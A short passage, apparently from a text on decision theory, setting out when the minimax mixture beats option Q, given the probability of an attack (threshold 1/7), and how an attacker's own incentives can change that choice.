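If $q$ is below 1/7, this loss is lowest at $w=0$, so the best choice is Q. If $q$ is above 1/7, it is lowest at $w=3/7$, the minimax mixture, and using P more often than that raises the loss. Anyone who thinks an attack is likelier than 1 in 7 therefore has an ordinary justification for the worst-case choice. The chooser can look for evidence about the probability of an attack, for example in records of past attacks.

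This reasoning assumes that the attacker wants what the chooser wants to avoid. If attackers profit from losses in B but lose money on every attack in A, they will never attack in A. If they always attack in B, Q loses nothing, while the minimax mixture still loses 24/7 (about 3.43).
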